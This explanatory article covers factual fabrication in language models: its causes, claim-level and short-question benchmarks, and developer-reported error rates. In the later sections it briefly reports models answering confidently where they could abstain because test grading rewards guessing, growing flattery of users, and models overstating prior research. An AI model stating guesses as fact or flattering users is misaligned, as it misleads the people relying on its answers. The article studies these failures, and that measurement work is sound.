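# Factual fabrication in open-ended text generation: causes, measurement and mitigations

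## Open-ended text generation and its factual errors

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In open-ended text generation, a person gives the model a prompt, such as a question or the first sentence of an article, and the model continues from it without a source document that determines what the text must say. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do this when someone asks for a biography or an explanation of a disease. The result nearly always reads well, and much of it is true, but it may also contain factual errors, which are false statements presented as fact. For example, it may name a scientist who never existed or quote a remark that nobody made, in the same tone as the correct sentences around it.

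### How a language model writes

Models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word usually has a token to itself, while a rare surname breaks up into several. GPT-2, which the company OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a text $x$ as a product, with one factor for each token $s_i$ given all the tokens before it:

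$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The model's only task is to estimate those factors, which it does using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the values of these parameters, of which GPT-2 has 1.5 billion.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs through a large collection of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues gathered web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with at least three "karma" (the site's approval points), which left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. The karma rule was a rough test of whether people had found a page worth looking at, but it did not test whether the page was accurate.

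The training objective does not refer to truth. Pretraining still teaches a model many facts, because a model that puts a high probability on "Paris" after "the capital of France is" predicts web text better than one that does not. These facts are a by-product, and their coverage is uneven.

A language model generates text one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Always picking the most likely token makes the output highly repetitive, as *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* (Keydana and Luraschi, 2019), a tutorial on GPT-2, explains. Software therefore usually draws at random from the more likely tokens, using rules such as nucleus sampling.

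A model with only pretraining, called a base model, just continues text. Keydana and Luraschi gave GPT-2 a passage about climate change, two questions with their answers, and a third question, about what is happening to glaciers. GPT-2 output the beginning of another question, about the Arctic sea.

In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions by training it further on examples of good responses and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same for a much stronger model. These models still generate the reply one token at a time.

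### Writing with a source and without one

Summarising and translating use the same machinery as open-ended generation, but the prompt contains a text that the output has to match. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation and printed some of its failures. In one French sentence, a man explains that his free hernia operation would let him work again. In GPT-2's English, an "operation gratuity" that someone had promised him "would not allow him to travel". Anyone who reads French can see that this is wrong without knowing anything about the man.

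The translation lacks faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source text. Factuality is agreement with the world, and a text can have either property without the other. For example, a faithful summary of a mistaken article is false, while a summary that adds a correct date missing from the article is true but unfaithful.

Open-ended generation has no source text to check claims against, so they must be checked against facts about the world, which is much harder. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, point out that most earlier work measured faithfulness in models tuned for a particular task. In free continuation, they found that the biggest difficulty was finding the relevant knowledge. They used Wikipedia as a sensible compromise, but this means that a true statement missing from Wikipedia can count as an error.

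### The unicorn sample

In the best-known early example of open-ended generation, GPT-2 continued a news-style story from two opening sentences written by a person. In those sentences, a scientist discovers a herd of unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes, and the unicorns speak perfect English.

Its continuation names the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and introduces Dr. Jorge Pérez, "an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz", who found the valley with several companions. Speaking to the press, Pérez describes the view from a peak, compares the animals' speech to a dialect, and suggests that their command of English is "a sign of evolution, or at least a change in social organization". The article also includes the customary caution that only DNA could settle where the creatures came from.

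None of this happened, and the prediction mechanism largely explains why the text contains it anyway. Science reporting on the web follows a pattern in which a description of the discovery is followed by the discoverer's name, title and university, and then a quotation. A model that has learned this pattern assigns a high probability to a name where one belongs, even when, as here, the discovery is invented and there is no correct name to supply. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, calls the model "chameleon-like" because its output takes on the style and content of the prompt, so a false prompt in the style of news produces more false news.

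Radford and colleagues picked the sample as the best of ten, so it makes GPT-2's prose look better than it typically was. The fabrication did not depend on that selection, because any coherent continuation of the opening would have had to make things up.

Whether the unicorn story contains factual errors depends on how it is used. The person who typed the prompt knew that unicorns don't exist, and fiction that a user asks for is not a factual error, because nobody presents it as fact. If a website published the same text as news, every statement about Pérez would be false, and a reader might believe some of them. GPT-2's only information about the intended use was the prompt, which looked like journalism.

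If the story ran as news, Pérez's remarks would be fabrications, meaning false statements that the model composed itself and that no training document contained. Other errors are copied from the training text. For example, many web pages claim that Einstein failed mathematics at school, and a model that repeats the claim has reproduced its training text accurately. Removing those pages takes away the source of the copied error, but a fabrication has no source page to remove. The two kinds of error look alike in the output, and telling them apart requires searching the training text. Outsiders often cannot do this because the full text is not public. OpenAI, for example, released only a subset of GPT-2's corpus.

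The story also goes wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the outside world. In the prompt the unicorns speak "perfect English". By the sixth paragraph of the continuation it has become "fairly regular English". This is a contradiction of the prompt, and a reader can catch it with no knowledge of zoology or the Andes. It would be a flaw in a fairy tale too. (The continuation contradicts itself as well: the animals take their name from a "distinctive horn" and in the next sentence have four.)

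### Errors after a true opening

Language models make factual errors even when they continue a true opening sentence, though they make more after a false one. Lee and colleagues gave models both kinds of opening and measured the share of names, dates and places in the continuations that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For their largest model, a base model with 530 billion parameters, the share was 28.0% after false openings and 20.9% after true ones. The model's most likely token was chosen at every step in these runs, so random sampling cannot explain either number.

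They then read through errors that this model made under the same likeliest-token rule, and two types stood out. The first was mixing up names. When writing about the film *The Best of Me*, the model attributed the novel behind it to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Forman is also an American novelist, and her books resemble his, which is presumably why her name was the likeliest one. The second was fabricating facts, as in the statement that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. Here the model filled in an occupation because the sentence needed one, rather than confusing two similar well-known answers.

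Lee and colleagues interpret both errors as wrong associations between things that occur in different parts of the training text but in similar contexts. They also note that the corpus contains fiction, which may contribute to statements like the one about Witwer's father. This interpretation fits the way pretraining works, but it is based on reading the outputs and does not show which documents, if any, led to either sentence. One error is easier for a reader to check than the other, because a quick search shows who wrote a bestseller, while the occupation of someone's father may not be recorded anywhere easy to find.

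### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

"Hallucination" is the field's usual word for these errors. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself logically, or has no reliable basis. The word comes from disorders of perception. A model writing from its parameters perceives nothing, and it produces false sentences by the same procedure as true ones, so the word wrongly suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally malfunctions. "Confabulation" is the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. It suits the Witwer sentence fairly well, although it implies a human memory and a human patient, and Lamba and colleagues offer it only as an explanatory analogy. "Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk produced without concern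 for whether it is true. The word places the fault in the procedure rather than in individual errors, which implies that even the correct sentences are correct by accident. This seems about right for the pretraining objective but too strong for the facts that pretraining instils, and it fits even less well once developers reward a model for accuracy in post-training.

### Why length matters

A small error rate adds up quickly over a long text. Take a claim to be one short statement that a reader can check by itself. If each claim is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a text of $n$ claims is entirely free of error with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$ and $n = 50$,

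$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364,$$

so the text is clean only about 36% of the time. With 10 claims the figure is 82%, and with 100 it is 13%. For a 50-claim text to come out clean nine times in ten, each claim would have to be right with probability 0.998, which means cutting the error rate roughly tenfold.

Errors are not quite independent. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies and marked each claim as supported or not. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one next to it was wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but they found no significant link between claims further apart. If each claim depends only on the one before it, a correlation of that size raises the 36% to about 40%. The subject matter probably causes a larger departure from independence. Errors will be more common in texts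 about obscure people than in texts about famous ones, and a correlation measured inside each text does not capture that difference.

The value of $p$ also falls as the text gets longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies of 183 people at different lengths, the share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned reliably and turning to facts it has learned less reliably. A longer text therefore contains more claims, and each is less likely on average to be supported. In one of their experiments, the biographies contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, and 91% of these were supported. This leaves five or six unsupported claims per biography, and if claims were independent, only about three in a thousand such biographies would have none.

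Error rates have since fallen considerably. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 system card, covers prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, and another model graded their responses.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
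| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The two percentages for GPT-5 are close, even though a response contains seven or eight claims, because the rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per response does not. By the formula above, roughly 29% of those GPT-5 responses would contain an error, major or minor. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it noted that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response because most responses make many claims.

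Measuring whether a response contains any error remains useful even for the strongest recent models. OpenAI reports this measure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so error rates in everyday use should be much lower.

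## Measuring accuracy in long generated text

An error rate such as GPT-4o's 12.9% of claims depends on how researchers split the text into claims and what they check each claim against. They have tried several methods for both, and the same text can score quite differently under each.

### Matching names and sentences

FactualityPrompts, a test that Lee and colleagues built in 2022, consists of 8,000 true and 8,000 false opening sentences for a model to continue. It does not split the continuations into separate claims. The openings average under ten tokens and come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators paraphrased or altered sentences from Wikipedia, so each one is paired with an article that supports or refutes it. The false openings simulate users who start from a mistake. In one, the American sitcom *Modern Family* is "solely" Dutch, and the 530-billion-parameter model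 continued it by crediting the series to a Dutch broadcasting company.

Each model wrote continuations of up to 150 tokens. The researchers filtered out sentences that contained no names, or that contained a first-person pronoun or a question mark, because these are mostly opinion and small talk. They then computed two scores. The first is the named-entity error, the share of missing names, dates and places already described:

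$$NE_{ER} = \frac{|\text{names in the continuation that are absent from the article}|}{|\text{all names in the continuation}|}$$

A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The other score is the entailment ratio:

$$Entail_R = \frac{|\text{continuations that the article entails}|}{|\text{all continuations}|}$$

To compute the score, a program picks two sentences from the article, the one most similar to the continuation in wording and the one most similar in meaning. A small model then decides whether they support the continuation, contradict it or do neither, and only support counts toward the score.

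Matching names does not check how the names relate to each other. Given an opening about the film *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, the largest model wrote that the crew had shot it in Endora, Iowa. Endora is the fictional town where the story takes place, and the film was shot in Texas. An article about the film will mention Endora, so name matching counts the name as correct and misses the false claim.

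To test whether the scores track human judgement, Lee and colleagues had people check 200 continuations against Wikipedia. Two crowd workers and one expert, who was one of the paper's authors, labelled each continuation as factual or not. The entailment ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with the expert's labels, and the named-entity error had a correlation of −0.77 (negative because a high error should go with a "not factual" label). With the majority vote of all three, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46. Lee and colleagues emphasise the expert's figures because, they say, the task needs patience and careful reading. That is plausible, but the stronger correlations then depend on the judgement of one person who knew the project. Because the labels were based on Wikipedia, this check also could not reveal errors that come from relying on Wikipedia.

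The scores were good enough to show a clear effect of model size. Lee and colleagues compared five models with the same pretraining corpus, here on true openings with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9:

| Parameters | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 0.9% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 7.1% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 11.8% |

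The scores are useful for ranking models, but neither column gives the share of statements that are false. An entailment ratio of 11.8% does not mean that 88% of the continuations were wrong, since most of what a model writes about a film or a city is neither stated nor contradicted in two sentences of an encyclopedia. Larger models improved less on false openings than on true ones, so the gap in named-entity error between the two grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may follow the prompt better, even when it is wrong.

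### Scoring claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, moved the unit of measurement from the name to the claim. They had models write biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles, and scored each biography in four steps:

1. A language model splits every sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. A search program retrieves the passages of Wikipedia most relevant to each statement.
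3. A second model reads the passages and decides whether they support the statement.
4. The score is the share of statements with support, averaged over all the biographies.

This share, $S/(S+N)$ for $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, is the factual precision. Human annotators first measured it on biographies of 183 people, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58%. The automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues had measured over 90% for GPT-4o's biographies.

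Precision does not measure how much information a text contains. A one-sentence biography scores 100% if the sentence is correct. Refusals are excluded from the average, so a model that declines to write about obscure people is not scored on its hardest cases.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, addressed both the narrow subject matter and the missing credit for content. GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 questions in their prompt set, LongFact, which covers 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE, also splits a response into claims, but then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with the person's name. It discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes Google queries, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and decides whether the results support the claim.

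To credit content, they added a form of recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer about, say, the Eiffel Tower should contain, so they chose a number $K$ of supported facts that a reader might want and measured how far the response gets towards it:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

$F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low, and it is zero when $S=0$. Suppose a response has 8 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and $K$ is 20. Precision is $8/10 = 0.8$, recall is $8/20 = 0.4$, and

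$$F_1@20 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53.$$

A response with two claims, both correct, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its $F_1@20$ is 0.18. A response with 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89.

The choice of $K$ reflects a judgement about how long an answer should be, and it can determine which model scores higher. In OpenAI's 2025 chart of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5's non-thinking version, which replaced GPT-4o, had errors in 9.6% of its claims, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. It also made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 against 6.8. With these averages in the formula, $K=5$ gives the newer model about 0.95 and GPT-4o 0.93, while $K=8$ gives the newer model 0.81 and GPT-4o 0.86. Averages are a rough substitute for scoring each response separately, but the reversal does not depend on small differences.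 Wei and colleagues set $K$ to 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of facts in the responses they collected, and both values favour long answers.

FActScore and SAFE assume that nearly every sentence contains something to check. That holds for biographies, but much ordinary text is advice, opinion or supposition. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore uses a model instructed to extract only verifiable claims and to leave out advice, hypotheticals, personal experience and stories. The model also receives the neighbouring sentences so that it can work out what each sentence refers to. Human judges found the resulting claims more sensible than those from competing methods across eight kinds of task. When 16 models were scored, a good result on one task, such as biographies, did not reliably predict a good result on another, such as answering long questions. A biography score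 is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on other tasks.

### Where claim scores go wrong

Splitting can turn a false sentence into true claims. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. Splitting the sentence into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" gives two supported claims and a precision of 100%, while leaving it whole gives 0%. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore depends on the splitting method, so part of an apparent difference between models can come from the splitting method.

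*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that models sometimes write a biography that mixes two people with the same name. FActScore passes the biography because every claim is true of one of them, even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

Checking against Wikipedia marks some true statements as errors because Wikipedia doesn't cover them. Searching the whole web fills many of these gaps, but the web also contains the mistakes that models copy. Search therefore catches fabrications better than it catches copied errors. If many pages say that Einstein failed mathematics, a checker that looks for supporting pages will find them and count the claim as correct.

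Vague and repetitive text can score very well. Lee and colleagues gave their largest model the opening "San Francisco is the location of a bridge" and had it always choose the most likely token. It wrote that the bridge is located in San Francisco, then repeated that sentence until it reached the length limit. The named-entity error of this text would be zero. Claim scoring has the same weakness. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Core* that adding obvious or repeated claims raises a FActScore. Measuring recall does not solve the problem. If the response with 8 supported and 2 unsupported claims gains 8 trivial ones ("she was a person", "she lived on Earth"), its precision rises to 0.89 and its recall to 0.8, and $F_1@20$ goes from 0.53 to 0.84, although the reader learns nothing new. *Core* addresses this by selecting only claims that are informative and different from one another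 before scoring.

Measured accuracy also depends on the judge that checks each claim. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The crowd workers were therefore the weaker judges, but SAFE was still wrong in about a quarter of the disputed cases, and those errors amount to roughly 7% of all claims. OpenAI reported a similar result for the model that graded GPT-5. People agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and when staff inspected the disagreements, they found that it had tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

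Errors of this size mattered less when models were wrong 40% of the time. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong claims, $d$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of correct claims that it wrongly marks as errors. The measured error rate is then

$$e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

Suppose a fairly good judge catches 75% of false claims ($d = 0.75$) and wrongly flags 1% of true ones ($f = 0.01$). If a model is wrong on 10% of claims, the measured error rate is 8.4%, which is slightly too low. If a model is wrong on 1%, the measured rate is 1.7%, and more than half of the flagged claims are actually true. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between today's best models therefore mean little unless the developer also publishes the judge's error rates on similar claims.

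### Text meant as fiction

None of these tools can determine whether a text is supposed to be true. Lee and colleagues' filter would keep the sentence in GPT-2's unicorn story that introduces Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, because it contains names, no "I" and no question mark. The filter would also keep almost all of a third-person short story, whose inventions would then be scored as errors, and would remove most sentences from a first-person novel or a truthful memoir. VeriScore's instruction to leave out stories helps when the text is obviously a story. But the unicorn text is written as news, and an extractor that reads a few sentences at a time processes it as an ordinary report about a biologist.

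Evaluators have to decide which claims to check based on what the user asked for and where the text will appear, not on the text alone. A precision score is not useful for a fairy tale, but a user who asks for a historical novel may want accurate battle dates and an invented hero. In that case, only the claims about real events should be checked.

### Confident errors and hedged ones

Claim scores usually group all unsupported claims together, whether the model stated them flatly or wrote "I'm not sure, but it may have been 1911". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucination research in general has blurred this difference. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who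 answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, and four reported doing so in their own work.

In their alternative, they take a question the model answered incorrectly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but no hints. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they label the error a "semantic illusion". If none does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they label it "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as hallucination. If every attempt is wrong and none is hedged, they label it a "confabulation". About ten rewordings were enough to make the labels fairly stable.

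In two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors and confabulations 36%. When the instructions allowed the models to reply "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So the models would hedge on most of the confabulations if the instructions allowed it, and a test without that option will count them all as confident falsehoods.

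The labels also revealed differences in how well existing remedies work that a single overall error rate would have hidden. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest scores to answers that were already hedged, where a reader needs the warning least. With the "I don't know" instruction in place, they missed half of the remaining confabulations. They corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected around 20% of confabulations.

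The criterion for a "semantic illusion" is loose, however, because one correct answer in any condition is enough. In the typical case, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced a correct answer. Some of these will be lucky guesses, especially where a question has few plausible answers, and so don't show that the model had the knowledge. The labels also don't separate fabrications from copied errors, since a model that has learned the Einstein story from the web may repeat it under every wording. The experiments used only short trivia questions and small models. Applying the test to a 50-claim biography would mean asking about each claim about ten times, or 500 extra queries for one text, and nobody seems to have tried it at scale.

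### The error rates that developers publish

Developers now use claim scoring to report progress. Their figures are the best available evidence on current models, but two figures are comparable only if they come from the same test.

OpenAI's 2025 results for GPT-5 illustrate why. The thinking version's 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses on ChatGPT traffic compare with 12.7% and 22.0% in OpenAI's chart for o3, the earlier reasoning model that OpenAI names as its predecessor. A few months later OpenAI tested GPT-5 again alongside its successors. The news site Aigazine gives these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2:

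| Model (thinking versions) | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two tests, GPT-5's error rate per claim fell to a quarter while its rate per response rose by half, presumably because the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims had changed. Comparisons within the table are sound, and they show that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The like-for-like reduction in errors per claim from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is about a quarter, whereas comparing GPT-5's 4.5% from the earlier test with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest a reduction of more than four fifths.

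In 2026 OpenAI has often reported relative improvements on deliberately hard prompts. The *Public evidence library* of the fact-checking site Claimer lists two such figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model that spring. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged a factual error. Without the starting rate, a reader cannot tell whether a halving is a drop from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%.

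OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and inexpensive model, on October 26, 2026. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that its factual error rate on OpenAI's own benchmarks was 16.7%, down from 53.6%, at low reasoning effort, a setting in which the model works only briefly before replying. Blake does not name the model behind the 53.6%, but it is likely GPT-5.6 Terra, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the new model as a significant step up from that one and includes a section on factuality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the same release, discusses hallucinations and cases flagged by users under separate headings.

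Blake reads the 16.7% as a failure in one response out of six and calls it the minimum that companies should expect in practice. But ordinary requests should fail less often, because a benchmark on which the older model failed more than half the time must consist largely of hard prompts. The meaning of the figure also depends on whether it is a rate per response or per claim. If 16.7% of responses contain an error and a response makes about seven claims, as in the 2025 chart, the error rate per claim would be around 2.5%. If 16.7% of claims are wrong, nearly three quarters of seven-claim responses would contain an error. The figures do support a reduction in errors of about 69% from the older model to the new one on the same difficult test.

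### Invented references

References are the easiest claims to check, because a paper with a given title and authors either exists or does not. Invented references were among the most notorious fabrications of early chatbots, but the newest models rarely produce them. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 widely cited behaviours of language models, most of them weaknesses, that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. They used the prompts from the original papers. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (in the Russian magazine TechInsider, November 2026) that almost half of the behaviours, including inventing references, had practically vanished in the new models, after 16 months on average. Three weaknesses had become worse, including the tendency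 to flatter the user.

Reusing the old prompts is a good way to measure change because the test stays the same across models. But developers have had years to see those prompts and train against them, so a drop in errors on a well-known test may overstate the improvement on unpublished questions.

A false claim can still cite a real paper. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 previously unstudied research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra was right about 98% of them, but it plainly called the question unstudied in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models generally described related papers as if they had already answered part of the question. All six leading systems had a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between their direct judgments and their ordinary answers, and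 across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps. A checker that only confirms that the cited papers exist would not catch this error.

Checking the claims against the papers' full texts works much better. When Zyskind had the models do this as a separate task, they recognised most of the overstatements. Zyskind then built each answer from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. This raised the share of Astra's answers that clearly reported an open question from 8% to 95%.

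## Short-question tests and the reward for guessing

Splitting a long text into claims and judging each one introduces errors of its own. Researchers can avoid both steps by asking questions that have one short answer, such as a name or a date, and comparing the model's reply with that answer. These tests also show how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, which claim scores mostly don't measure.

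### SimpleQA

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind LongFact) describes its 4,326 questions. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One annotator wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and OpenAI kept it only if their answers matched. OpenAI also required at least one of four replies from its own models to be wrong, so the questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. The team estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

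A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply that names the wrong person counts as incorrect. These are some of the 2024 results, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

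The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer to nine questions in ten and Haiku to one in five.

The F-score also rewards guessing. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted, it equals

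$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by answering when it is at least 50% sure. By the same algebra, the break-even point is lower, at about half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from guesses that are right only one time in four.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cleaned up the questions to produce *SimpleQA Verified*. The original set had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut it to 1,000 questions and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that three leading models had all got wrong, so the new test is about as hard as the old one. Models with search tools score nearly 100% on it, so it is useful only for measuring what a model can recall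 without looking anything up.

### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

Three rates describe a model's results on such a test. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share that it declines to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it does not give a correct answer.

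Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 5/55 ≈ 9% |

Model A wins on accuracy, but it gives ten times as many wrong answers.

Something similar happened with two of OpenAI's small models. In the results that Haas and colleagues published, o4-mini attempted nearly every question, answering 23.0% correctly and 73.5% incorrectly. Its successor, GPT-5 mini, attempted only 40.4%, answering 17.3% of all the questions correctly and 23.1% incorrectly. The newer model therefore ranks lower on accuracy alone, even though its hallucination rate was 28%, compared with 95% for o4-mini.

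The hallucination rate can also mislead unless it is read alongside accuracy, because it depends on how much the model knows. If model B learned the answers to 40 of the questions it had declined, it would have 85 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 9% to 33% even though it made no more mistakes.

### PersonQA

Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives these results:

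| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate, as published |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The published hallucination rate appears to be a share of all questions, since o3's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA in the same system card add up to exactly 100%. If so, the rate as a share of questions not answered correctly is about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. This makes o3 the worst of the three, whereas o4-mini is the worst by OpenAI's measure.

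The doubling of the error rate from o1 to o3 attracted many headlines because o3 was the newer and stronger model. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more correct ones and more false ones, and added that the cause needed more research. The figures fit that description, since o3's accuracy rose by 12 points and its error rate by 17. Outsiders could not investigate further because OpenAI had apparently shared no other details of the test, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time. He was also unsure that the result deserved the headlines.

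### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One explanation for this behaviour is that most tests give models no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question about Kalai's birthday that ends "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even a random date, with a probability of about 1/365 of being right, is a better response than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, because whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one must be positive. They also derive a statistical lower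 bound on the errors of base models, but their argument about grading concerns why errors survive post-training.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, as they stood in mid-2025, to find out how common such grading is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

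The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know", which could count as a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user. The scoring guide gives such replies 3 or 4, and gives 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations.

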